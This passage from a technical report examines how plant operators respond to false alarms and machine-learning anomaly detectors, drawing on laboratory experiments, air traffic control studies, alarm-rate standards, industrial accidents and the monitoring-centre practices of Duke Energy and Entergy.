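Schuler's participants ignored alarms more over time even though they could check them, whereas in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment ignoring fell slightly between the first and second halves. The points lost by checking may explain part of the difference. Schuler's participants lost about 4 points on the joystick task when they looked at the images, and a correct decision about a threat earned at most 5. Checking improves on the better guess by at most 2.5 points on average, and only when an alarm is equally likely to be true or false. Checking therefore lost more points than it gained on average, and the participants slowly discovered this. The joystick task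 also needed constant attention, much like the heavier workload under which participants in Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment began ignoring alarms again.

Average trust hardly changed during this time. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every trial, and the group with the worst alarms averaged 48 out of 100 in both the first and last quarters of the session. Over the same period, their unchecked compliance fell from 26% to 6%. Schuler notes that some individuals' trust may have risen while others' fell. Still, a plant that only surveyed its operators' trust could easily overlook a change this large in their behavior.

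Early experience may also have lasting effects. Schuler describes a maritime simulation in which Hutchinson and colleagues changed an aid's accuracy between 55% and 95% partway through. People slowly used the aid more when it improved, but their use fell by a larger amount when it got worse. If plant staff behave similarly, they may be slow to return to a detector whose threshold was initially too low, even after an engineer corrects it.

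### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

The evidence so far has mostly concerned compliance. The psychologist Joachim Meyer argued that compliance and reliance respond to different errors. False alarms should lower compliance, because people learn that the alarm can be wrong when it sounds, while misses should lower reliance, because people learn that a fault can occur when the alarm is silent. If a detector never misses a fault, an operator has no reason to watch the gauges while it is silent, however many false alarms it raises.

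Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went outside its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The participants with imperfect alarms knew which kind of error to expect.

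Misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's argument predicts. When the alarm that missed most failures did sound, people responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm. False alarms clearly lowered compliance, slowing the response to a true alarm to 1.69 seconds. They also lowered reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alarm, when someone who relied on the alarm would give the joystick their full attention. The average error was 243 in the group with false alarms, 182 in the group with misses, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. People in the group with false alarms were apparently watching the gauge even though their alarm had never missed a failure.

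Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Alarms grab attention, and this group heard far more of them than any other.
- False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may give people the idea that the whole system is unreliable.
- People may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this one, because the group took longer to respond.

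The group heard an alarm in 72 of its 80 trials, or more than once every 40 seconds, and 44% of the alarms were false. Watching the gauge before an alarm therefore seems a reasonable precaution, even if it didn't speed anyone up. Operators are much less likely to do this when alarms come once a day.

Other results fit Meyer's argument better. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots fly a simulated course while an alarm warned them of nearby aircraft. Making the alarm more prone to false warnings lowered compliance but improved their flying. However, while Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to an alarm that never missed, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm's threshold, which raised false alarms from 10 to 16 in every 80 aircraft but cut misses from 10 to 4. The drop in misses would have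 given the pilots good reason to rely on the alarm's silence.

Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms weakened reliance. In their first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the fewest misses relied on the green light, even though the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 50% across those groups. They hadn't designed the experiment to settle the dispute, and they point out that other studies agree with Dixon and colleagues.

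An engineer who adjusts a detector's threshold usually reduces either false alarms or misses by increasing the other, as Wickens and Colcombe did. If the adjustment causes more false alarms and fewer misses, compliance will probably fall. Reliance may rise because there are fewer misses, but very frequent false alarms could cancel out that increase.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon be too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) compared 495 of these alerts with the aircraft's radar tracks to look for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers. They judged 45% of the alerts to be false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they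 responded no more slowly, and there was no evidence that they were neglecting true alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) add in a companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, that aircraft at the centres with more false alerts didn't lose their required separation any more often.

This seems to contradict the laboratory work, but the alerts may have been true often enough. Even at the worst centre, 42% were true, and Getty and colleagues still saw quick responses at 39%. The study therefore gives little evidence of what controllers would do if nine alerts in ten were false.

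Controllers could also check each alert against the radar display, much as the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment could check a container. The display seems to have mattered, because controllers complied less with the alert and relied more on the absence of an alert when a conflict was hard to visualise. A worn bearing is even harder to see from a control room, so the hard-to-visualise conflicts are probably the better guide to how people treat an anomaly detector.

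The controllers had often already dealt with the conflict. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice recordings from US facilities to study how controllers responded to 607 conflict alerts. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of conflict alerts got no response. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. That is far more than 45% because they included alerts that were technically correct but gave the controller no useful information.

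None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample, including the unanswered ones, led to an operational error, the official term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly apart. But a sample of that size could easily miss a rare failure. If the alerts were independent, the true rate could be as high as one error in about 500 alerts. The US Federal Aviation Administration requested the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

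The effect of expertise is harder to isolate because neither study compared experienced controllers with beginners. Much of an experienced controller's skill presumably lies in foreseeing conflicts before the alert sounds. The two studies may also overlap, since both drew on five centres of the same type and Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Wickens for comments on their analysis.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. In most cases the system had combined its sensor data badly and shown one aircraft as two. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, seven said they simply suppressed these alerts and 19 said they analysed them before acknowledging them. No incidents followed, possibly because the controllers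 had other, more accurate warnings. The study relied on controllers' own accounts of what they usually did, so the real share who dismissed alerts without looking may well be higher. Still, it suggests that many professionals will keep checking an alarm that is almost never right if it sounds only about once a day and they can see for themselves whether it is correct.

### From student experiments to a plant where faults are rare

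The students in these experiments saw faults often. Failures occurred in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials, 10% to 50% of Schuler's, and 5% to 81% of Manzey and colleagues' containers. A plant may have one fault in a month of continuous monitoring, and this difference affects the forecast of how its operators will respond.

When faults are rare, the predictive value falls below the range that the experiments covered. Manzey and colleagues tested values as low as 10%, and Schuler as low as 18%, but the detector that checked a machine every 30 seconds had a value of 1%. Operators would probably ignore alarms more often at 1% than at 10%, but that is an extrapolation.

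The students also found out within seconds whether an alarm was true, and Manzey and colleagues showed them the system's record. A technician in a plant may wait weeks to find out, and may see only false alarms in the meantime. At a predictive value of 1%, about half of new technicians would find that their first 69 alarms were all false. They could reasonably conclude that the detector didn't work, even if it caught 90% of faults.

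A miss in a plant can do far more harm than a false alarm, which should make operators less willing to ignore alarms than the students, whose game scored both errors equally. But the students needed only a mouse click to comply. Manzey and colleagues think this may have exaggerated compliance at high predictive values, because responding to a real alarm usually takes much more work.

Plants also have rules for responding to alarms, and according to Manzey and colleagues, the usual rule in chemical plant control rooms is to respond to every one. They recommend making such rules binding when an alarm is often false, nobody can check it and a miss would have very serious consequences. An operator who follows such a rule may comply with an alarm that a student would have ignored, but the rule doesn't give an overworked operator more time to respond properly.

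The experiments are therefore better at predicting which way behaviour will change than how often people will respond. The district heating detector has an estimated predictive value of 28%, and most staff will probably check its alarms if they have time and can look up the substation's data quickly. If the same staff have a second urgent job or lose access to the data, they will probably leave more alarms unanswered. Air traffic controllers are professionals, but their good record is probably an optimistic guide for plants, because they are already watching the traffic that their alerts describe, whereas a plant operator who gets a bearing alarm may have been looking at something else.

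### Relying too much on a silent alarm

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the detector when it raises no alarm. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants could not check the containers themselves, and all of them relied on the green light when it was right at least 86% of the time. At 86%, one in seven containers given a green light was faulty. Relying on the light still earned the most points, but few plants could accept that many missed faults.

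When participants could check, a few misses were enough to make them more careful. In the second experiment, they never checked a green light that was right 98% of the time, but at 93%, they checked about 40% of the time. The extra task in the fourth experiment removed most of this caution. Participants checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were right, and only about 30% even when only 72% were right. High workload therefore increases both errors, since busy people ignore more alarms when most are false and check less when the alarm is silent.

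People can also come to rely more on an aid with experience while their decisions get worse. In Schuler's group with a predictive value of 57%, the aid was right in 82% of silent trials. Participants relied on its silence without checking in 45% of those trials at the start and 61% at the end. Their accuracy in silent trials fell from 84% to 76%, but their total scores rose because they spent more time on the joystick task. The scoring rewarded this because participants who missed a threat lost only the points they would have earned for finding it. Plant staff who are judged mainly on output may also start to check less, but a fault they miss can wreck a machine.

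Frequent misses seem to keep people from relying too much on an alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, participants whose alarm missed 32 failures caught about 95% of them by watching the gauge, though they controlled the joystick less well than people with a perfect alarm. They knew that the alarm missed failures and saw it happen repeatedly. In a plant, however, misses are rare and staff may not hear about them until much later.

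Rare faults also make a detector's silence seem more trustworthy than it is. In the weekly turbine records, the detector was right 99.8% of the time when it was silent, yet it missed two of the ten faults. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time on the same 1,000 records. Staff who judge a detector by how often it is right when silent could hardly tell the two apart.

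## Keeping the number of alarms within what an operator can handle

An operator may miss a true alarm because they don't believe it or because they don't have time for it. Disbelief causes the cry-wolf effect, and a higher positive predictive value should reduce it. Lack of time depends on how many alarms arrive together, so an operator may not have time to respond to them all even if every alarm is true. A plant that installs hundreds of anomaly detectors risks both problems.

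### Disbelief and lack of time in two explosions

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the number of alarms as one of several causes. The others included a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and staff trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

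Four years later, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). They received 300 to 400 alarms on an ordinary day and 8,500 during one incident, at about 12 a minute. The Energy Institute concludes that they had little choice. That is surely true of the incident, but 400 alarms a day is one every three and a half minutes, and lack of time doesn't easily explain ignoring alarms at that rate. More likely, operators had come to think many of the alarms weren't worth answering.

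*Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes a survey of alarm systems that HSE commissioned. Their full report opens with an invented accident, which Foord reprints in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*. An operator called Reg is trying to save a plant after its reactor trips. Alarms arrive at more than 30 a minute for 20 minutes, and Reg silences them without looking at the list. When he finally opens it, it is eight pages long and over half the alarms are high priority. He pages through quickly and misses the alarm for a high level in a surge tank, halfway down page five, and a gas release follows. Bransby and Jenkinson based Reg's behaviour on reported incidents and on a plant trip they had observed. Nothing in the story suggests that Reg would have doubted the surge tank alarm if he had read it.

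### The EEMUA and ISA limits

EEMUA 191, the British guide to alarm systems, first appeared in 1999 and drew heavily on Bransby and Jenkinson's work. It has one set of limits for normal running and another for the ten minutes after a major upset. Reising and Montgomery (2005) reproduce both in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. Their study team filled in gaps the guide had left at 2 to 5 and 10 to 20 alarms.

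| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Normal running (average) | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
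| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

Milford Haven's 25 alarms a minute would be 250 in ten minutes. Above 100, the guide expects operators to abandon the alarm system altogether.

The American standard, ISA-18.2, sets much the same limits as EEMUA's guide, with one to two alarms per ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in any ten minutes. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's figures came from "consensus estimates" and that ISA essentially reused them, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that EEMUA issued a fourth edition of its guide in December 2024.

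Some support for the upset limit came later. Reising and two other colleagues analysed videos of operators handling upsets in simulator training, and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Other research suggested that people shouldn't be busy for more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one operator nearly four hours.

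The limit of one alarm per ten minutes in normal running roughly matches the ten minutes that the IChemE Safety Centre gives for dealing with one alarm. At this rate, an operator can usually finish with one alarm before the next arrives. In an upset, the operator has far less time for each alarm and can do little more than make a first response.

### Testing the limits on students and operators

Strobhar belongs to the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and control system vendors, which paid Louisiana State University to test the limits. In the first experiment, more than 30 students ran a simulated pipeline for ten-minute periods with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. The researchers measured how quickly the students acknowledged each alarm and began to correct the problem, and whether they took the right action. Performance was almost identical from 1 to 10 alarms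 and clearly worse at 20.

In the second experiment, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers each faced alarms for 60 minutes at a steady rate of 15, 20, 25 or 30 per ten minutes. Strobhar and Craig Harvey of the university describe the results in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where unanswered alarms began to queue. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave 20 seconds for each, so someone who needs 26 can finish only about 23 of them.

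The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At 10 alarms in ten minutes the two groups did about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were roughly twice as fast. A plant's managers may therefore not notice how much it depends on experienced operators until there is an upset.

These results make the EEMUA limits look cautious, and Chemical Processing reaches the same conclusion. But the participants had almost nothing to do except answer alarms, while a real operator also adjusts the process, talks to field staff and fills in records. In the professionals' test, 80% of the alarms were low priority and only 5% were high, so even at the top rate they faced 1.5 high-priority alarms every ten minutes. The alarms also came from a simulator with known faults and remedies. Investigating an anomaly detector's alarm could easily take several minutes. At three minutes each, an operator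 could not finish four of them in ten minutes.

### What plants achieve

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group led by the control system maker Honeywell, collected monthly alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. Reising and Montgomery report that the consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77, compared with an average of about five in the earlier HSE survey. Around a third averaged less than one, so the limit for normal running is achievable.

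The results for upsets were worse. No console stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and only two came close. At 24 of the 37 consoles, at least one period had more than 100 alarms. The consortium didn't record when upsets occurred, so the two best consoles may simply have had few of them while the data were being collected.

Typical plants were probably worse than this at the time. The consortium's members said their better consoles were overrepresented because data from them was easier to get. The Energy Institute gives averages of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day, depending on the industry, compared with a recommended 144, though these figures seem to come from a company that sells alarm software.

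### Speed of presentation and share of relevant alarms

Removing irrelevant alarms makes the remaining ones arrive less often and makes a larger share of them relevant. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. Their 45 volunteers, none of them control room staff, watched a scrolling list of messages from a real power plant. They had to classify each message as irrelevant or as one of four target alarms, while also judging whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets.

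People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which didn't differ from each other. The share of targets had no detectable effect, but each combination of speed and share had only five participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't include any share above 10%.

This result doesn't show that a detector's positive predictive value is unimportant, because the irrelevant messages in the experiment were worded differently from the targets, and anyone who read them could tell them apart. A false alarm about a bearing reads exactly like a true one. The experiment tested how people find a known message among many others, which was Reg's problem with the surge tank.

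All three speeds were also far above the EEMUA limits. People coped with one message every eight seconds, which is 75 in ten minutes. Stanton and colleagues mention a more realistic simulation in which control room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute as long as they had nothing else to do. Reading a message takes far less time than responding to it, so the number of messages only indicates workload if most of them need a response. In one fertiliser plant, only 7% of alarms led to any action.

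The other 93% may still have been useful. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study of an advanced alarm display that removed 80% of the alarms and coloured the rest by importance. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. A 1985 experiment with another system that used logical rules to remove alarms found no improvement in performance. Stanton and colleagues argue that operators use apparently redundant alarms to follow what the plant is doing, and without them have to search for the same information elsewhere. The 1989 researchers suggested instead that the extra actions reflected better diagnosis, but that is hard to reconcile with the longer recovery time.

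### Long periods without alarms

A long quiet period can also make people worse at handling an alarm. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, had 36 people with no nuclear experience each watch a simulated reactor for four hours at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A single alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and the participant had to clear it by following a written procedure. When the alarm sounded after 1.5 hours, 92% of participants cleared it, compared with 58% after 2.5 hours and 33% after 3.5 hours.

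The decline is less impressive than it looks because the session ended at four hours, which left later groups less time. Participants who succeeded took 51 minutes on average, but the last group had only 30 minutes, as Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge. The deadline may also have affected the comparison between the first group, which had 150 minutes, and the middle group, which had 90.

The study's other comparison is fairer, because both groups had the same time limits. Of the 18 participants who could use the internet, phones and books while they waited, 8 cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 who could not. Participants spent 44% of their time attending to something unrelated to the reactor, and those without phones often looked around the room. Thornburg and colleagues suggest fewer distractions and shorter shifts or more breaks. Their results don't suggest that false alarms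 would help keep people alert.

### How many detectors one operator can take

The detector in the earlier example makes a decision every 30 seconds and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it raises 2.88 false alarms a day on average if every flag counts as an alarm. Fifty such detectors raise 144 a day, or one every ten minutes, and 500 raise ten every ten minutes.

| Detectors | False alarms a day | Average per ten minutes | Periods with more than ten |
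|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 144 | 1 | Practically none |
| 250 | 720 | 5 | 1.4%, or about two a day |
| 500 | 1,440 | 10 | 42%, or about 60 a day |

The false alarms from 50 detectors therefore use up an operator's whole allowance for normal running, and those from 500 keep the operator at the edge of an alarm flood all day. At 49 seconds per alarm, the false alarms from 500 detectors would take 82% of the operator's time. Most control rooms can't take on even 50 detectors, since the average console in the consortium's study already had 2.3 alarms every ten minutes.

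The last column assumes that the detectors raise false alarms independently, but in a plant they don't. A shutdown, a change of feedstock or a heatwave can push many machines at once outside the conditions in the detectors' training data. If 11 of the 500 detectors respond to the same disturbance within ten minutes, the operator has an alarm flood. This is most likely during an upset, when the fixed limit alarms also go off most often.

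An engineer can use the operator's alarm allowance to calculate the false-positive rate each detector needs. If 500 detectors share half the allowance, they can produce 72 false alarms a day, or about one a week each. For detectors that make a decision every 30 seconds, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000. Counting each run of flags as one alarm makes the limit easier to meet. If flags come in runs of ten, the 500 original detectors produce one false alarm every ten minutes instead of one every minute. Many plants also send slow faults to remote analysts, so those faults don't count against the operator's allowance.

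### Removing alarms

Plants usually start with rationalisation, in which a team reviews every alarm and keeps only those that meet the definition and have a response. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant from Bransby and Jenkinson's research that averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms accounted for 85% of the activity. One of them sounded 921 times in a week, or about every 11 minutes, which almost filled the operator's allowance by itself. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average rate fell by 26%.

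That still left more than seven alarms every ten minutes. Completely fixing only the nine worst would have left about 1.5. The same probably applies to detectors. A few badly fitted models or drifting sensors can produce most of the false alarms, and an engineer can find them by counting alarms per detector.

Rationalisation may remove an alarm that someone needs, because operators can disagree about which alarms are useful. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) used a questionnaire that EEMUA 191 recommends. Qualified operators worked through identical simulated faults, 13 of them in one exercise and six in another, and rated each alarm from "action" to "nuisance". Agreement was 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. In the larger exercise, several alarms got both the best and the worst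 rating. A review team that consults one experienced operator could therefore delete alarms that operators on the next shift need.

### Suppressing alarms by plant state

Many alarms are useful only in some states of the plant. When a pump is shut down deliberately, for example, low flow downstream is expected, so a low-flow alarm is unnecessary. State-based suppression hides such alarms while the plant is in the relevant state, which can remove much of an alarm flood without permanently deleting any alarms.

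Suppression is dangerous if it outlasts the plant state it was meant for, or if the software has the state wrong. Foord gives several examples of protection that had quietly stopped working. At one plant handling liquefied natural gas, operators had to reset each alarm by hand before it could sound again. If an alarm irritated them, they deliberately didn't reset it, so it stayed silent the next time the reading passed its limit. At another, liquid at −160 °C leaked into an ordinary steel pipe that could have cracked in the cold. The low-temperature trip should have prevented this, but someone had left it in its test position. To an operator, a suppressed alarm looks the same as one that is silent because the plant is healthy. Suppression should therefore end automatically when the state does, and operators should be able to see a list of suppressed alarms.

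### Grouping and ranking alarms

Ranking keeps every alarm but shows the most important first. In the experiment with Louisiana students, grouping the list by priority instead of time improved performance by about 40% when 20 alarms arrived in ten minutes. The professionals gained less, possibly because they saw so few high-priority alarms, though 80% of them preferred the grouped list.

Both groups kept up with important alarms by spending less time on the others. A low-priority alarm can therefore go unnoticed at the bottom of a ranked list for as long as the flood lasts. That is acceptable if the priorities are right, with alarms that can't wait an hour, such as a high level in a surge tank, ranked above those that can, such as a slow bearing fault. Ranking also fails if too many alarms have top priority. EEMUA suggests giving 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Foord describes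 a Mediterranean gas platform where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, and the operators said the priorities gave them no idea where to start.

Software can also combine related alarms into one message, such as a single "cooling water lost" instead of a dozen alarms for hot bearings. The operator has less to read, but if one of those bearings is also failing for another reason, the combined message hides it.

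### A machine learning filter in a simulated nuclear control room

Engineers normally write the rules for state-based suppression by hand, which is a lot of work. Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, tried to learn the rules from data instead. A reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) sets off 20 to 30 alarms across several panels in older control rooms, but can bring up 150 to 200 on a single screen in a modernised one.

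Langstrand and colleagues trained a neural network on simulator runs of a normal shutdown and of an accidental reactor trip in which emergency cooling water also started unnecessarily. The network takes ten seconds of readings from 655 process signals and predicts which of 751 alarms should be on. If an alarm is on but the network strongly predicts that it should be off, the software marks it as unexpected.

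Langstrand and colleagues then tested the software on a simulated trip caused by a reactor coolant leak. It marked 36 of the 105 alarms as unexpected. Only seven of the first 50 were unexpected, which would leave operators far fewer to read at the most urgent moment. The researchers say these seven showed why the reactor had tripped. In the normal shutdown, the software wrongly marked six expected alarms as unexpected, an error that is harmless if it stays rare. When the researchers added a broken steam pipe to that shutdown, the number of alarms grew from 41 to 89. The software marked 46 of the new ones as unexpected, so it filtered out very few of them.

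Hiding an alarm that matters is the more worrying error. A leak sets off some of the same alarms as any other trip, and the filter classes these as expected because they occurred in the harmless trips it was trained on. An operator who saw only the other 36 alarms would lose evidence about how the plant was responding, much as Stanton and colleagues warned. Two scenarios are too few to show how often the filter would hide an alarm that mattered. If the training data contains nuisance alarms, the network will learn to class those as expected too.

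Two former operators of the plant on which the simulator is modelled reviewed the results. They wouldn't give a definite answer when asked whether the software had suppressed the right alarms. They commented that 89 alarms would not lead an operator quickly to a broken steam pipe, because the software didn't separate causes from consequences. Steam valves closing after a pipe breaks, for example, is abnormal but doesn't help anyone find the break. In the coolant leak, the falling pressure and level would have drawn the operator's attention to the plant itself, and the operator would have tripped the reactor by hand before the filter could help much.

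They also suggested leaving the normal alarm display unchanged and putting the filter's output on a separate screen. Operators could then check anything the filter had left out, though they would have one more screen to read during an emergency.

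## Deciding who sees a machine learning alarm first

Control room operators can handle few extra alarms, so a plant has to decide which detector alarms to send to them and which to send instead to analysts in a monitoring centre or to the engineers who plan maintenance. The choice affects how soon somebody acts and how often the operators find that an alarm was right.

Operators, system engineers and remote specialists know different things about a machine. In *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models in Online Monitoring* (2020), Al Rashdan and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe how nuclear plants divide the work. Operators are present day and night and can respond to a fast fault, but they know each system less deeply than the engineer responsible for it. System engineers regularly inspect their equipment and study its data, but they aren't always at the plant.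 Specialists in a remote centre know the detection software well and see data from many plants, but they can't hear or smell the machine.

Whoever gets the alarm has to work out what it means. Commercial detectors are usually black boxes to their users, and some anomalies last for years without causing harm, as Al Rashdan and colleagues point out. Telling harmless anomalies from real faults takes expertise and time.

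| First recipient | Suits faults that develop over | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room operator | Minutes | Can act at once | Gets mostly false alarms and has little time to check them |
| Monitoring centre analyst | Hours to months | Can compare the machine with many similar ones | Dismisses a real fault, or can't persuade the plant to act |
| Maintenance planner | Weeks to months | Can fit the work into a planned stop | May not look at the alarm soon enough |

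### Triage at Duke Energy

Duke Energy, a large American utility, sends its detectors' alarms to monitoring centres in North Carolina, Indiana and Florida. Greg Augspurger, the centres' technical manager, described the results in *Getting the Right Information to the Right Person at the Right Time* (2018), an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*. Analysts opened a case for about 1% of alarms, and 70% of cases were actionable. They dismissed the rest of the alarms and retrained the software where necessary, for example after a cold spell caused many false alarms.

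Out of 10,000 alarms, 100 become cases and 70 matter. An operator who hears only about the cases gets warnings that are right 70% of the time, while the detector's own alarms are right 0.7% of the time. This could greatly change how the operator responds. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments usually checked or complied with alarms that were true 70% of the time, and none of them had an alarm that was true as rarely as 0.7% of the time.

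The 70% of cases that were actionable did not necessarily involve failing machines. *DIAGNOSTICS, PROGNOSTICS*, Makansi's trade journal article about monitoring centres, reports that faulty instruments accounted for half of one centre's advisories and as many as 70% at others. If Duke's cases were similar, between 35 and 49 of the 70 would be sensor repairs. These are worth doing because bad sensors cause false alarms, but an operator who expected a failing pump may remember the call as another false alarm. However, analysts may close some of the 30 unhelpful cases without calling the plant, in which case operators would find the centre right more than 70% of the time.

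Augspurger also said the centres made more than 400 useful finds in 2017. If each find was one actionable case, the analysts opened about 570 cases that year and received about 57,000 alarms, or 157 a day. Duke has over 60 plants, and its centre covers 87% of the fleet, according to *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story*, a page by AVEVA, which supplies the software. On these figures, the analysts received about three alarms per plant per day.

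Triage at Duke probably does more to preserve operators' trust in alarms than to save them time. Most control rooms could find time for three more alarms a day, but at Duke's ratios only about one in 140 would be useful, so an operator would see a useful one roughly every seven weeks.

### The price of triage

The most visible cost is labour. AVEVA lists five analysts and more than 11,000 detection models. If the analysts split 57,000 alarms a year, each would check about 44 per working day, with 11 minutes for each alarm if they did nothing else. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different years. If each check costs $20, as in the earlier example, sorting the alarms would cost about $1.1 million a year, or $2,900 per useful find. That is cheap if the find saves a pump that would cost $20,000 to $400,000 to rebuild, but expensive if it leads only to a new sensor.

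Triage also takes time. Duke's analysts once noticed a step in the vibration of a newly rebuilt steam turbine, too small for the plant's operators to see. The analysts thought the machine might be settling in. A month later the vibration took another small step, and the analysts and operators agreed to stop the turbine. It had been shedding pieces of its blades. Augspurger thought it would probably have torn itself apart, at a cost of up to $35 million. Waiting for more evidence meant running a damaged machine for a month, but it was reasonable, because stopping a turbine after every small change would mean opening a lot of healthy ones.

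An alarm may wait before anyone looks at it. In a March 2026 job notice for an analyst, Duke Energy described a centre that had grown to more than 12,500 models and checked them five days a week. On that schedule, an alarm raised on Friday evening could wait until Monday.

The hardest drawback to measure is that analysts dismiss some real faults. If one in every thousand of the 9,900 dismissed alarms was real, the analysts would have lost about 10 true alarms and kept 70, losing one in eight. If one in every hundred was real, they would have been right about 99% of the alarms they dismissed but still lost 99 true ones, more than they kept.

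Dismissing a valid alarm may not mean missing the fault, because a worsening machine tends to raise another alarm, as the turbine did. Duke Energy also has its analysts read each day's reports of plant events and ask "should M&D [the monitoring and diagnostics centre] have notified", and tells them to aim for no "preventable" misses. This review should find dismissed alarms that ended in a recorded event, though it can't find faults that maintenance staff happened to repair in time. Augspurger's figures don't include a count of misses.

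### How Entergy's specialists check an alarm

Entergy, another American utility, opened a monitoring centre near Houston in 2002. Power Magazine's *Entergy's "big catch"* describes its work. Nine specialists covered the centre around the clock, with two on each shift, one from operations and one with a background in instruments or maintenance. Their detection software ran on 36 generating units. When it flagged an anomaly that looked real to a specialist, the specialist went through these steps:

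1. Compare the readings with their expected values, past trends and similar units, to decide whether the cause is a bad sensor, a change in the process or a fault in the equipment.
2. Search the maintenance system to see whether the plant already knows.
3. If it doesn't, email the shift operators about a minor problem, or phone the control room if a shutdown, damage or injury is imminent.

Searching the maintenance system spares operators warnings that are true but useless. A specialist also attended the company's morning meeting about which units would run, and the centre kept a list of planned starts, stops and tests. Both would help the specialists recognise readings that had changed only because the plant was running differently.

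At 12:59 p.m. on 13 December 2007, the software flagged rising vibration in a bearing on the generator of Waterford Unit 2, and at 1:39 it flagged a second bearing. The specialist phoned the control room and recommended measuring the vibration as soon as possible. A vibration expert was on the way by 3:20, when the highest readings were only just at the plant's own alarm level. The shutdown began at 5:48. Engineers later found a crack at least 1.5 inches deep running halfway around the generator shaft.

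Entergy's staff believed that the shaft would have broken before the shutdown planned for later that night. They put the cost of the repair at about $5 million and the cost of a failure at $20 million to $40 million, not counting injuries. A centre can evidently deal with a fault that leaves only a few hours to act, but only if someone is on duty. Makansi reports that several utilities later cut round-the-clock staffing, in one case to weekdays only. The less experienced crews on night shifts probably need the centre's help most.

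### A shared queue at GE

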